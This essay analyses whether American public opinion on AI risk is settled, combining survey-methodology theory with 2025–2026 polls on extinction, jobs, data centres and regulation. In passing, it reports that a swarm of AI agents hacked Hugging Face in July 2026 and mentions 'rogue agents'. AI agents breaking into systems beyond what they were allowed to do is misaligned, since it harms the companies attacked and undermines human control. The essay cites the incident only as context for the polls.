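# Whether public opinion on AI risk is still unformed, and what that means for campaigns

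## What it means for an opinion to be unformed

Public opinion on AI risk is what people outside the field believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and what they want done about them. These dangers range from lost jobs to the much larger risks of loss of control and extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the danger that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity. Both concern advanced AI, meaning present frontier systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow, rather than the AI in everyday products. Researchers have surveyed attitudes to AI since at least 2014, but most of the evidence is American and does not transfer easily to other countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues,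 2025) reviewed the survey literature and found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons.

As of autumn 2026, American poll results look one-sided. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and that about 8 in 10 want the government to keep it under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). CBS News reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though very few want to stop development completely (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

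Campaigners still disagree over whether the public has made up its mind about AI risk, and the answer affects how they spend their money. An awareness campaign tries to change what a broad public knows, believes or worries about, while mobilisation gets people who already agree to vote on the issue, write to representatives, donate, join or protest. There is a case for informing people first if most of them have no real view yet, but telling them again achieves little if they settled the matter some time ago.

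A single poll cannot show whether an opinion is formed. The 64% may be people who worried last year and will worry next year, or they may include many who found "too fast" plausible when asked and soon forgot the subject. CBS News reported a margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 points for its sample of 2,051 adults, but that figure measures only chance variation in who was sampled, not whether those people had a view.

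### Answers from people with no view

A formed opinion is one that a person holds before being asked about it, repeats when asked again later, connects to other beliefs, considers important and keeps after hearing counter-arguments. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who had no view until the interviewer asked for one. The two look identical in a survey because both are recorded as the same answer.

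The political scientist Philip Converse made non-attitudes a central problem of opinion research in his 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". He used a panel survey that interviewed the same people about every two years over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. Most opinion trends come instead from repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample each time. These show change in the total but don't show who changed.

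Converse doubted that people were simply changing their minds, because across the three interviews a person's first answer predicted the third just as well as the second answer did. If opinions had been drifting, the more recent answer should have been the better predictor. He thought the data best fitted an account in which a hard core of the public holds perfectly stable views and everyone else answers at random.

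In a simplified model, a share *s* of people have a stable view on a two-sided question and the rest answer by coin flip. The share of people who give the same answer in two interviews is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. A share of thirteen in twenty, or 0.65, makes *s* equal to 0.3, which means seven people in ten had no opinion.

Converse's own test was stricter, and only one question passed it almost perfectly. That question was about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. He had chosen it because it was abstract and because little in the news was likely to change anyone's mind about it. Other questions did less well, and for those he allowed that a small third group had really changed sides. He also found that answers were less stable on subjects further from daily life. Answers about jobs were among the most stable, and answers to most foreign policy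 questions were among the least. If that holds for AI, answers about work should be more stable than answers about extinction.

Converse also went through the parts of the interviews where people talked in their own words, and picked out those who had raised a controversy without prompting. Their answers on that controversy were almost as stable as their party loyalties. He called such groups issue publics. None of the eight he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth of it. He thought the political effects of a controversy, such as letters to the editor and changed votes, come only from its issue public.

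### Vague questions and mixed minds

The main reply to Converse, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen 1975), treats each answer as the sum of a true opinion and an error. The error arises because questions and response categories are vague, so people have to guess how their views fit them. Suppose that only half of the variation in answers to a question reflects real differences between people. If nobody's opinion changes, the correlation between any two interviews will be 0.5. Converse had attributed this same pattern to random answers.

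When Achen estimated the size of this error and applied it to the earlier findings, he found that nearly all of the inconsistency came from the questions. He also found that groups of respondents differed only slightly in how well they understood what the interviewer was asking, which counts against the theory that the inconsistency comes from uninformed people. He also pointed to a footnote in which Converse admits he revised his questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

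So the same unstable answers support opposite conclusions. Converse interprets them as a sign that most people have no opinion, in which case a campaigner could supply one. Achen thinks people do have opinions, which polls measure imprecisely.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought both accounts inadequate. They observed that "measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in typical attitude questions, and that nobody had explained what it consisted of. Neither account dealt well with large, systematic changes either. In their best-known example, a Cold War experiment on question order, researchers asked half of a sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% agreed. The other half were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and agreement rose to 73%. People answering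 at random would not shift together like that, and such effects also occur among well-informed respondents.

Zaller and Feldman proposed that people have a mixture of "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings a few to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or the news has just raised, and the person answers based on those. One man in the interview study they drew on could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at welfare cheats. He had plenty of opinions, and his answer depended on which of them he was thinking about.

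Zaller's book of the same year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, made this part of a broader theory, the Receive-Accept-Sample model. People receive political messages, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. They accept or reject each message according to their existing leanings, often by looking at who sent it. When a pollster calls, they sample from what they have accepted. Party cues strongly influence which messages people accept. A party or its leaders signal which side of an issue is theirs, and supporters adopt it.

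Unlike Converse's model, this one allows answers to polls about AI to be both lopsided and shallow. People choosing at random spread themselves evenly over the options. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, only 8% said that AI was moving too slowly, so if people without a view chose evenly among the three answers, they made up at most about 24% of the sample. The majority for "too fast" could not have come from guessing alone, but it could have come from people with mainly alarming considerations in mind. The newspaper quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he did not know where the technology would end up. Someone like him may well answer "too fast" every time without having weighed the question.

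In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller conceded that his model covered less than he had claimed. He thought he had overrated the importance of opinions that leaders can induce. Newer research had shown that partisans repeat their party's line to pollsters but give it little weight when they vote. He also thought he had neglected latent opinions, which polls may miss but which can matter a great deal later. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, but Zaller thinks Kennedy was quite possibly right.

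In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the newest paper in the dispute, Jenke and King (2026) reject both of the original explanations. They ran 59 surveys, most of which asked people to choose between two options described by lists of attributes. They distracted respondents with a few similar questions, then repeated the first one word for word. Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes. Better question wording made no clear difference. Giving people the same prompt before the question both times, to call up the same considerations, did not make their answers more stable either, which counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation, at least in this setting. In other experiments, the researchers told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country. Someone who wants the better candidate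 should then pick A every time, but across eight such studies, about half of the respondents did not.

Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is inherent in human choice. If a person picks one side with probability *p* each time, the chance of giving different answers when asked twice is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If everyone had the same *p*, a switching rate of 23% would correspond to a *p* of about 0.87, which is a strong lean. Their respondents mostly made low-stakes choices between hypothetical options, and people may be more consistent about their own convictions. Still, if a fifth of the respondents in a panel changed their answer about AI, that would not by itself show that the public has no view.

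### Five tests

Psychologists have instead studied what strong attitudes do. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined attitude strength in 1995 as durability and impact. A strong attitude persists, resists change, affects how a person handles new information and guides behaviour. Together with the work on question wording and Converse's interest in whether a person's beliefs fit together, this gives five things to look for in the evidence on AI.

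1. The answer survives a change of wording. Researchers split a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. A large framing effect, meaning a change in stated opinion that comes from which aspect of the issue the question stresses, suggests that people were working out their answer on the spot. The comparison is fair only if both versions really ask the same thing.
2. The answer persists. Only a panel survey can show this for individuals. A steady total in repeated cross-sections is weaker evidence, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.
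3. The view resists counter-argument. Experimenters show a random part of the sample a message from the other side and measure how far its answers move, ideally again some weeks later.
4. The view fits the person's values or party. An opinion with such roots has something to hold it in place. Party agreement alone can mislead, for the reason that Zaller gave: people may repeat a line that they do not much care about.
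5. The view affects behaviour. This depends heavily on salience, which is how high people place an issue among others, or whether they name it at all without a prompt. The evidence here is thin. Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI ask what people think, and they warn that what people think does not translate directly into how they act.

The usual assumption that weak attitudes are easy to change and rarely lead to action has exceptions. According to *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since Petty and Krosnick's work, some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. People with weak attitudes can also behave more extremely when they feel a need to restore their certainty, so a burst of protest does not prove that the protesters hold a durable opinion.

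An opinion can pass some of the tests and fail others, as an invented respondent shows. Carol is a pharmacy technician in Ohio whose worry about AI passes four of them. In March a pollster asks her whether AI is developing too fast, and she says yes. She would have said the same if the question had opened with a line about medical research. She says yes again in October. When her brother-in-law tells her that computers only do what people program them to do, she doesn't change her mind, because she has distrusted large technology companies for years.

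The pollster also asks whether the government should ban the development of more powerful systems. In March, Carol supports a ban. In October, the pollster asks the same question right after one about competition with China, and she opposes it. On election day she votes based on grocery prices and could not say where either candidate stands on AI. A campaigner who saw only her March answers would count her as a supporter of a ban.

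### Three positions on the public and AI

Some observers think opinion is still open and that those who reach people early can shape it. In *On the Razor's Edge*, the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI, called opinion "finely balanced and at a delicate point" after its respondents split roughly into thirds over whether AI makes them hopeful about the future. The Ethical Tech Project concluded in *What Do Americans Think of AI?* that consumers are still making up their minds, so companies have a chance to show them what the technology is worth. In June 2025, 43% of American voters called AI good for society and 47% called it bad. Commenting on that split, the Republican pollster Daron Shaw told Fox News, in *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*, that voters were "all over the map".

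However, an even split is weak evidence that people are undecided, because a country would also split evenly if half its people were firmly for something and half were firmly against it. Also, these polls were about AI as a whole, and someone can be undecided about chatbots while having a definite view of machines that escape human control.

A second position is that opinion has already formed and is negative. Anyone who holds it will see little point in further warnings and will want to use the existing majority to pass laws. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that surveys Americans about AI, comes close to this view. In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, it inferred from its results that safety advocates can expect to do relatively well with strong proposals. This is a forecast of how the public will receive a policy, not a claim that people won't change their minds.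 Converse's objection applies to the forecast as well, since support in a survey may come largely from people outside the issue public.

The third position is that people already lean towards worry and control, but rank AI low among their concerns and have no firm idea of which policies they want. Fathom (2025), an organisation that combined national polling with focus groups in California and Ohio, described Americans as ambivalent about where AI is going but strongly in favour of oversight. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame psychological barriers, including that people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in extinction stories that connects to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala both work for the Seismic Foundation, so the same organisation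 has supplied arguments for two of the three positions. Those who hold this third view have reason to watch for a trigger event, a sudden and widely reported occurrence that temporarily raises an issue's salience.

The three positions predict different results on the five tests. If opinion is open, even the basic worry should change with the wording, fade between interviews and weaken when people hear a good counter-argument. If opinion is formed and negative, the worry should stay stable on all of those tests and also affect how people vote. If only the direction has formed, people should resemble Carol, with a stable worry, policy preferences that change with the question and votes that depend on something else.

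## What people say about the dangers of advanced AI

The newest American polls on AI risk were taken over about two weeks in September 2026, when there was a lot of alarming news about AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) links this and other breaches to fears of a catastrophe, and to a promise by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, to slow work on the most advanced models. On Zaller and Feldman's account, such news makes people give more worried answers. The September polls may therefore show more worry than the same people would have expressed in a quiet month.

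### The September polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure for concern about extinction risk. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those interviewed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups, and only about half of those people were very concerned.

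That question did not specify how AI would threaten survival. Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Some of the 73% were presumably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile state rather than a system that nobody can switch off. This is awkward for campaigns about loss of control, although people who think misuse is the bigger danger can still take loss of control seriously.

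CBS News, which polled from 16 to 18 September, also found that more respondents worried about people using AI models to do harm than about the models acting on their own, though it did not make them choose between the two. Respondents were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. The center interviewed 2,140 adults online or by telephone from 24 to 28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). NORC draws respondents from a panel it recruits by random sampling, which protects against the bias of panels that anyone can join.

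The same poll had people rate a list of priorities for the government, and 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times, only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. The figure for human control is weak evidence by itself, since hardly anyone would argue for AI outside human control. The lower ratings for the last two goals make it more informative, because people who were simply agreeing with every worthy-sounding goal would have rated them just as highly.

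### Concern and likelihood

People can be concerned about a danger without expecting it. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% rated it higher than moderate.

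The figure was lower still when voters were asked whether extinction was likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. Of those voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI, so roughly 2% thought it likely and listed AI.

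That 2% is the nearest thing in these polls to what Converse called an issue public, at least for extinction risk. The measure is strict, because it excludes someone who ranks AI third behind prices and health care, and the survey came before the Hugging Face hack. Even so, 2% is far below 73%. The 2% figure also means that most voters who listed AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely, so something else about the technology probably concerned them.

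The share of people who say they are "concerned" also falls when they can describe their feelings in other ways. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47% and "skeptical" with 38%. Caution is milder than fear, but a cautious respondent has to choose "somewhat concerned" when a poll offers only degrees of concern.

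### Which fears are widest and which are strongest

In June, the AI company Anthropic (2026) published the largest survey to rank the public's fears, the first in a planned series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The survey is Anthropic's own project, and its report names no outside funder, so the results come from a firm with a commercial interest in how people see AI. Even so, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government. Independent pollsters have found similarly low trust. Gallup (2026) reported that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

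Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to flag each one that personally concerned them, then rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. These percentages include everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they don't measure how strongly people worry.

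Each of the other 17 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents but fewer than half. One of them was AI "going rogue", the closest item to loss of control, which people cited less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Ten months after Anthropic's survey, Quinnipiac polled the same public and found 73% worried about a threat to human survival. Some of the difference may be a real rise in worry after the summer's incidents. Some must come from the format, since people need to be more worried to pick a harm from a list of 20 than to say "somewhat" when an interviewer raises it. Neither survey can show how much each factor contributed.

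Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better source on how strongly people feel. The centre, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults from a random-sample panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. It asked what impact AI would have on various parts of life over the next ten years, and reported "somewhat negative" and "very negative" answers separately. It also asked whether people opposed having new data centres in their area, meaning the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The table combines its results with those of Quinnipiac and Anthropic. The last column shows the strongest answers as a share of all worried answers, rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

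| Fear | Survey | Worried, negative or opposed | Strongest answer only | Strong share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% | 38% | 50% |
| Privacy and data security | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 45% | 65% |
| Children's safety online | Same | 61% | 40% | 65% |
| New data centres nearby | Same | 61% | 44% | 70% |
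| Jobs | Same | 58% | 32% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news online | Same | 51% | 28% | 55% |
| Environment | Same | 48% | 31% | 65% |
| Mental health | Same centre, February–March 2026 | 48% | 25% | 50% |
| Criminal use of AI | Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 25–50%, above "going rogue" | – | – |
| AI "going rogue" | Same | 25–50% | – | – |

Extinction risk has the widest concern in the table, partly because of the answers people could choose from. Annenberg's scale had a middle answer, that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 17% chose it on privacy and 23% on jobs. Quinnipiac's question on extinction had four answers and no middle, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side. The strongest answers are easier to compare, because few people with mixed feelings will choose an answer with "very" in it. On that measure, privacy and local data centres rank highest. A threat to human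 survival is about level with children's safety and somewhat ahead of jobs.

That result would surprise anyone who thinks extinction is too remote for ordinary people to worry about. It also conflicts with Anthropic's ranking, in which everyday harms rank highest and AI going rogue ranks well below job loss. Any such ranking depends partly on which options the pollster lists. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, but not about loss of control or extinction.

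Most people worry about AI's effect on work whenever pollsters ask about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 71% of adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more. In Quinnipiac's March phone survey of 1,397 adults, 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 7% expected more, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026).

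People are calmer about their own jobs. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 29% were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, including 10% who were very worried. Another 41% were not worried, and most of the rest were not working. Among people with work, about four in ten were worried. Converse's finding that answers about jobs are relatively stable may apply better to a threat that someone feels personally than to a forecast about the national labour market. In Anthropic's survey, 70% of people who never use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Heavy users may know more about AI's limits, or they may have liked technology to begin with.

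People also fear cognitive dependency more than they experience it. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. This does not make the worry a non-attitude, because people can hold firm opinions about a danger that has not reached them. But their worry must rest on something other than their own dependence on the technology, such as news stories, other people's children or a general distrust of screens.

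Opposition to data centres is the most intense item in the table relative to its size, and has the weakest link to advanced AI. It had reached 72% by late September in a Quinnipiac poll covered by Claims Journal. In March, the reasons opponents most often gave Quinnipiac were electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may never have thought about AI escaping human control. A campaign on extinction risk could make an ally of that person, but should not count them as a supporter.

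Fears about relationships are harder to measure. The closest measure is Annenberg's question on mental health, on which 48% expected harm. Anthropic found that therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular hopes for AI. Only 5% of Americans had used AI tools for companionship in an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI was wonderful for some purposes but could cause "a lack of personal connections". She was not bothered by how fast AI was developing.

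Many other people also hold mixed views. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and only 16% expected it to be bad. Curing diseases was also the most popular hope in Anthropic's survey. A campaign to stop AI development has to address this, because its opponents can point to medical advances that most people want.

### What people want done

More people support regulating AI than fear it will cause extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were against. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of adults, or about half of those without that concern, must support the standards anyway. The 86% is harder to dismiss than the 91% in the same poll who thought "guardrails" were important, because the question about standards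 mentioned slower development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation.

People seem to care about competition with China until they have to weigh it against safety. Claims Journal reported that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China is important, but noted that it was unclear how they ranked this against safety. An earlier poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* in December 2025, asked 1,001 registered voters to choose. Eight in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

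People disagree about how far to go. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Another 47% chose to slow down. At least 43% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop. Very few of CBS News' respondents wanted a complete stop, but that is a harsher proposal than Quinnipiac's halt until safety can be evaluated.

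Other surveys found quite different levels of support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, respondents chose between the view that AI is already good enough and companies should suspend development to reduce the risks, and the view that companies should continue because advanced AI could bring major benefits. Anthropic asked people to choose their top three ways of making sure AI benefits humanity. Only 27% included slowing development for safety, while 47% included making companies legally liable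 for harm.

The share of Americans who want a pause ranges from very few to nearly two-thirds across these polls, so it would be a mistake to quote any one figure. Support for safety standards is high regardless of who runs the poll. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that voters in its June poll chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The group chose those alternatives itself, which may have influenced the result, but Quinnipiac's result points the same way.

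The public is also unsure who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee it, 26% wanted state governments to do it and 24% preferred Congress. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. A bill in Congress has to settle this question, so lawmakers would get less guidance from the polls than the 86% suggests.

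### Russia and other countries

The Russian polling company Russian Field and the popular-science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that the further development of AI could slip out of human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% could not say. The newspaper describes the worried group as more than 60%, though its two figures total 59%.

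These results don't show that Russians are less worried than Americans. The Russian question was about loss of control rather than survival, and it offered the view that the fears are exaggerated as an equal alternative. Quinnipiac asked only how concerned people were. A fair comparison would need the same question in both countries.

Comparing age groups within each country is more revealing. Among Russians aged 60 and over, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned about AI than those over 60. A campaign that focuses on students in the United States because young people are more worried would not have the same reason to do so in Russia.

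Dreksler and colleagues were comparing attitudes to AI in general when they contrasted China and India with Britain and the United States. Someone in Delhi may expect AI to make India richer and still think it could escape human control, just as many Americans expect both medical breakthroughs and harm to privacy. The review dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover how Britons, Chinese or Indians reacted to the incidents of 2026.

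### How much a single poll can establish

A good poll can establish which way people lean. Guessing cannot explain the majority concerned about human survival, just as it could not explain the majority who said "too fast". Only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the least popular of the four answers, so if guessers pick each answer equally often, at most 44% were guessing. Without those 44%, 51% of the sample would still be concerned and 3% "not so concerned".

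A nationally representative poll can also show how widespread worry about AI is. The worry extends beyond people who follow technology. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users.

The questions people don't answer give a clue to whether they were worried before the interview. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents failed to answer the question about human survival, on which experts disagree fiercely. Yet 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives, which they should know more about. The likely reason is that "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer about almost any danger, whereas choosing between good and harm requires weighing them. People tend to give no opinion more often when a question requires more weighing. Annenberg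 found 30% unsure how AI would affect competition with China, and according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, about a third of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not say whether a slowdown would be good or bad.

A low rate of "don't know" answers is poor evidence that people have formed an opinion, and a strong answer isn't conclusive either. The 38% who were very concerned about human survival probably include most of the people with a lasting view, but one round of interviews in late September isn't enough to distinguish them from people who had just read about a swarm of rogue agents.

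## How answers change with the question

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed American adults a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick the likeliest. It estimated that 4% of the public would pick AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Later that year it asked a different sample whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

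Both results can be accurate, because a person can think nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe and still want governments to work on AI. But quoting either number alone would be misleading. A campaign group could use the 59% to claim that the public has accepted its case, and an AI company could use the 4% to claim that almost nobody has.

### Extinction risk in different formats

Large shares of people still agree when polls present them with a statement about AI risk. In October 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which advocates strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. A national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos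 that month asked people to rate the size of the risk instead. Only 33% called the risk of human extinction high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| What people were asked | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Agree that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival | Common Dreams, October 2026, three states | 60–65% |
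| Agree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 59% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 33% |
| Extinction from AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| The same within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
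| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

The share falls as the claim in the question gets stronger. People can agree that AI "could eventually" cause extinction without thinking it likely, but to pick AI as the most likely cause they must rank it above nuclear war. Deadlines also matter. In 2023, 44% told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, when the question gave no time period. That is twice the share who told Rethink Priorities that it was at least moderately likely within 50 years.

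Rethink Priorities also pointed out that people can be "concerned" about extinction without feeling anxious about it. To measure anxiety separately, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. In its early 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, 56% still gave one of those two answers. Some of the people who tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned about human survival probably go months without thinking about it.

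People may also hide a fear that might make them look foolish. Rethink Priorities tested this in 2023 by asking respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, only slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The method assumes that people judge others partly by their own private views, and they may guess badly. Still, the result doesn't suggest that many people are hiding this fear.

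### What people say in their own words

Open-ended questions show whether people have reasons for their answers. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, had everyone explain their answer, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. Their most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 9% said AI would stay under human control, and 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

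Many of these people were therefore objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and some said that AI needed careful monitoring. Some of them might have agreed with a statement that left the comparison out. The "not yet" answers had a different weakness, because they depended on what AI could do in 2023. One respondent thought the danger could not be close when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably, an argument that was harder to make after the Hugging Face hack.

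People who agreed with the statement generally had less to say. Many just repeated that AI was risky, though Rethink Priorities did not analyse their comments formally. Failing to explain a worry doesn't prove a non-attitude, since people can be sure that a neighbourhood is dangerous without knowing its crime figures. But someone who agreed because the statement sounded sensible would probably write the same kind of comment.

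For a newer study, *FOCUS POLL*, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April 2026 and recorded their spoken answers instead of having them type. The largest group, at 33%, was "concerned but mixed". A 28-year-old Republican in New Jersey found AI really helpful but potentially very dangerous, and did not know how much longer he could support it. He had considerations on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman would expect.

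The most common worries in that study were weak regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Extinction was not among them. Answers about jobs were some of the most personal, with people bringing up their own work and households. Most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell one from another.

All of these respondents were asked specifically about AI. People give it much less importance when they weigh it against other issues. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, ranked 39 issues by importance early in the year, and AI came 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Fewer people would probably name AI if a pollster asked for the country's most important problem without offering a list.

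### Agreeing with everything and having no middle answer

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. This is called acquiescence bias, and it could inflate the figures for every agree-or-disagree question in the table. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey allows a rough check, because about half the sample rated opposing statements about AI from −3 to +3. The average was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for one that developers should speed up to gain the benefits. People who agreed with one tended to disagree with the other, so acquiescence bias cannot explain most of the worry.

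In the same survey, some respondents rated a statement that put present ethical problems, such as bias, ahead of more speculative harms. Average agreement was 1.0, and people who agreed with it also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, although rival camps of researchers and activists often hold those two positions. Rethink Priorities thinks the public worries about both kinds of harm. Consistent with this, agreement rose to 1.4 when it removed the comparison from the ethics statement. But respondents may also have been reacting to the worried tone of both statements and ignoring the details. Either way, most people had not taken a side in the dispute between the camps.

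Offering a middle answer can change a headline even more. When Pew Research Center (2025) asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned, it also offers "equally concerned and excited". In June 2025, 50% were more concerned, 10% were more excited and 38% chose the middle answer. Online respondents saw no "don't know" option, and only 1% gave no answer. The 38% may therefore include people with strong feelings in each direction as well as people with hardly any feelings.

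Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the opposite. Someone could accurately report that only 28% were pessimistic, or that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but either statement would leave out the largest group, the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

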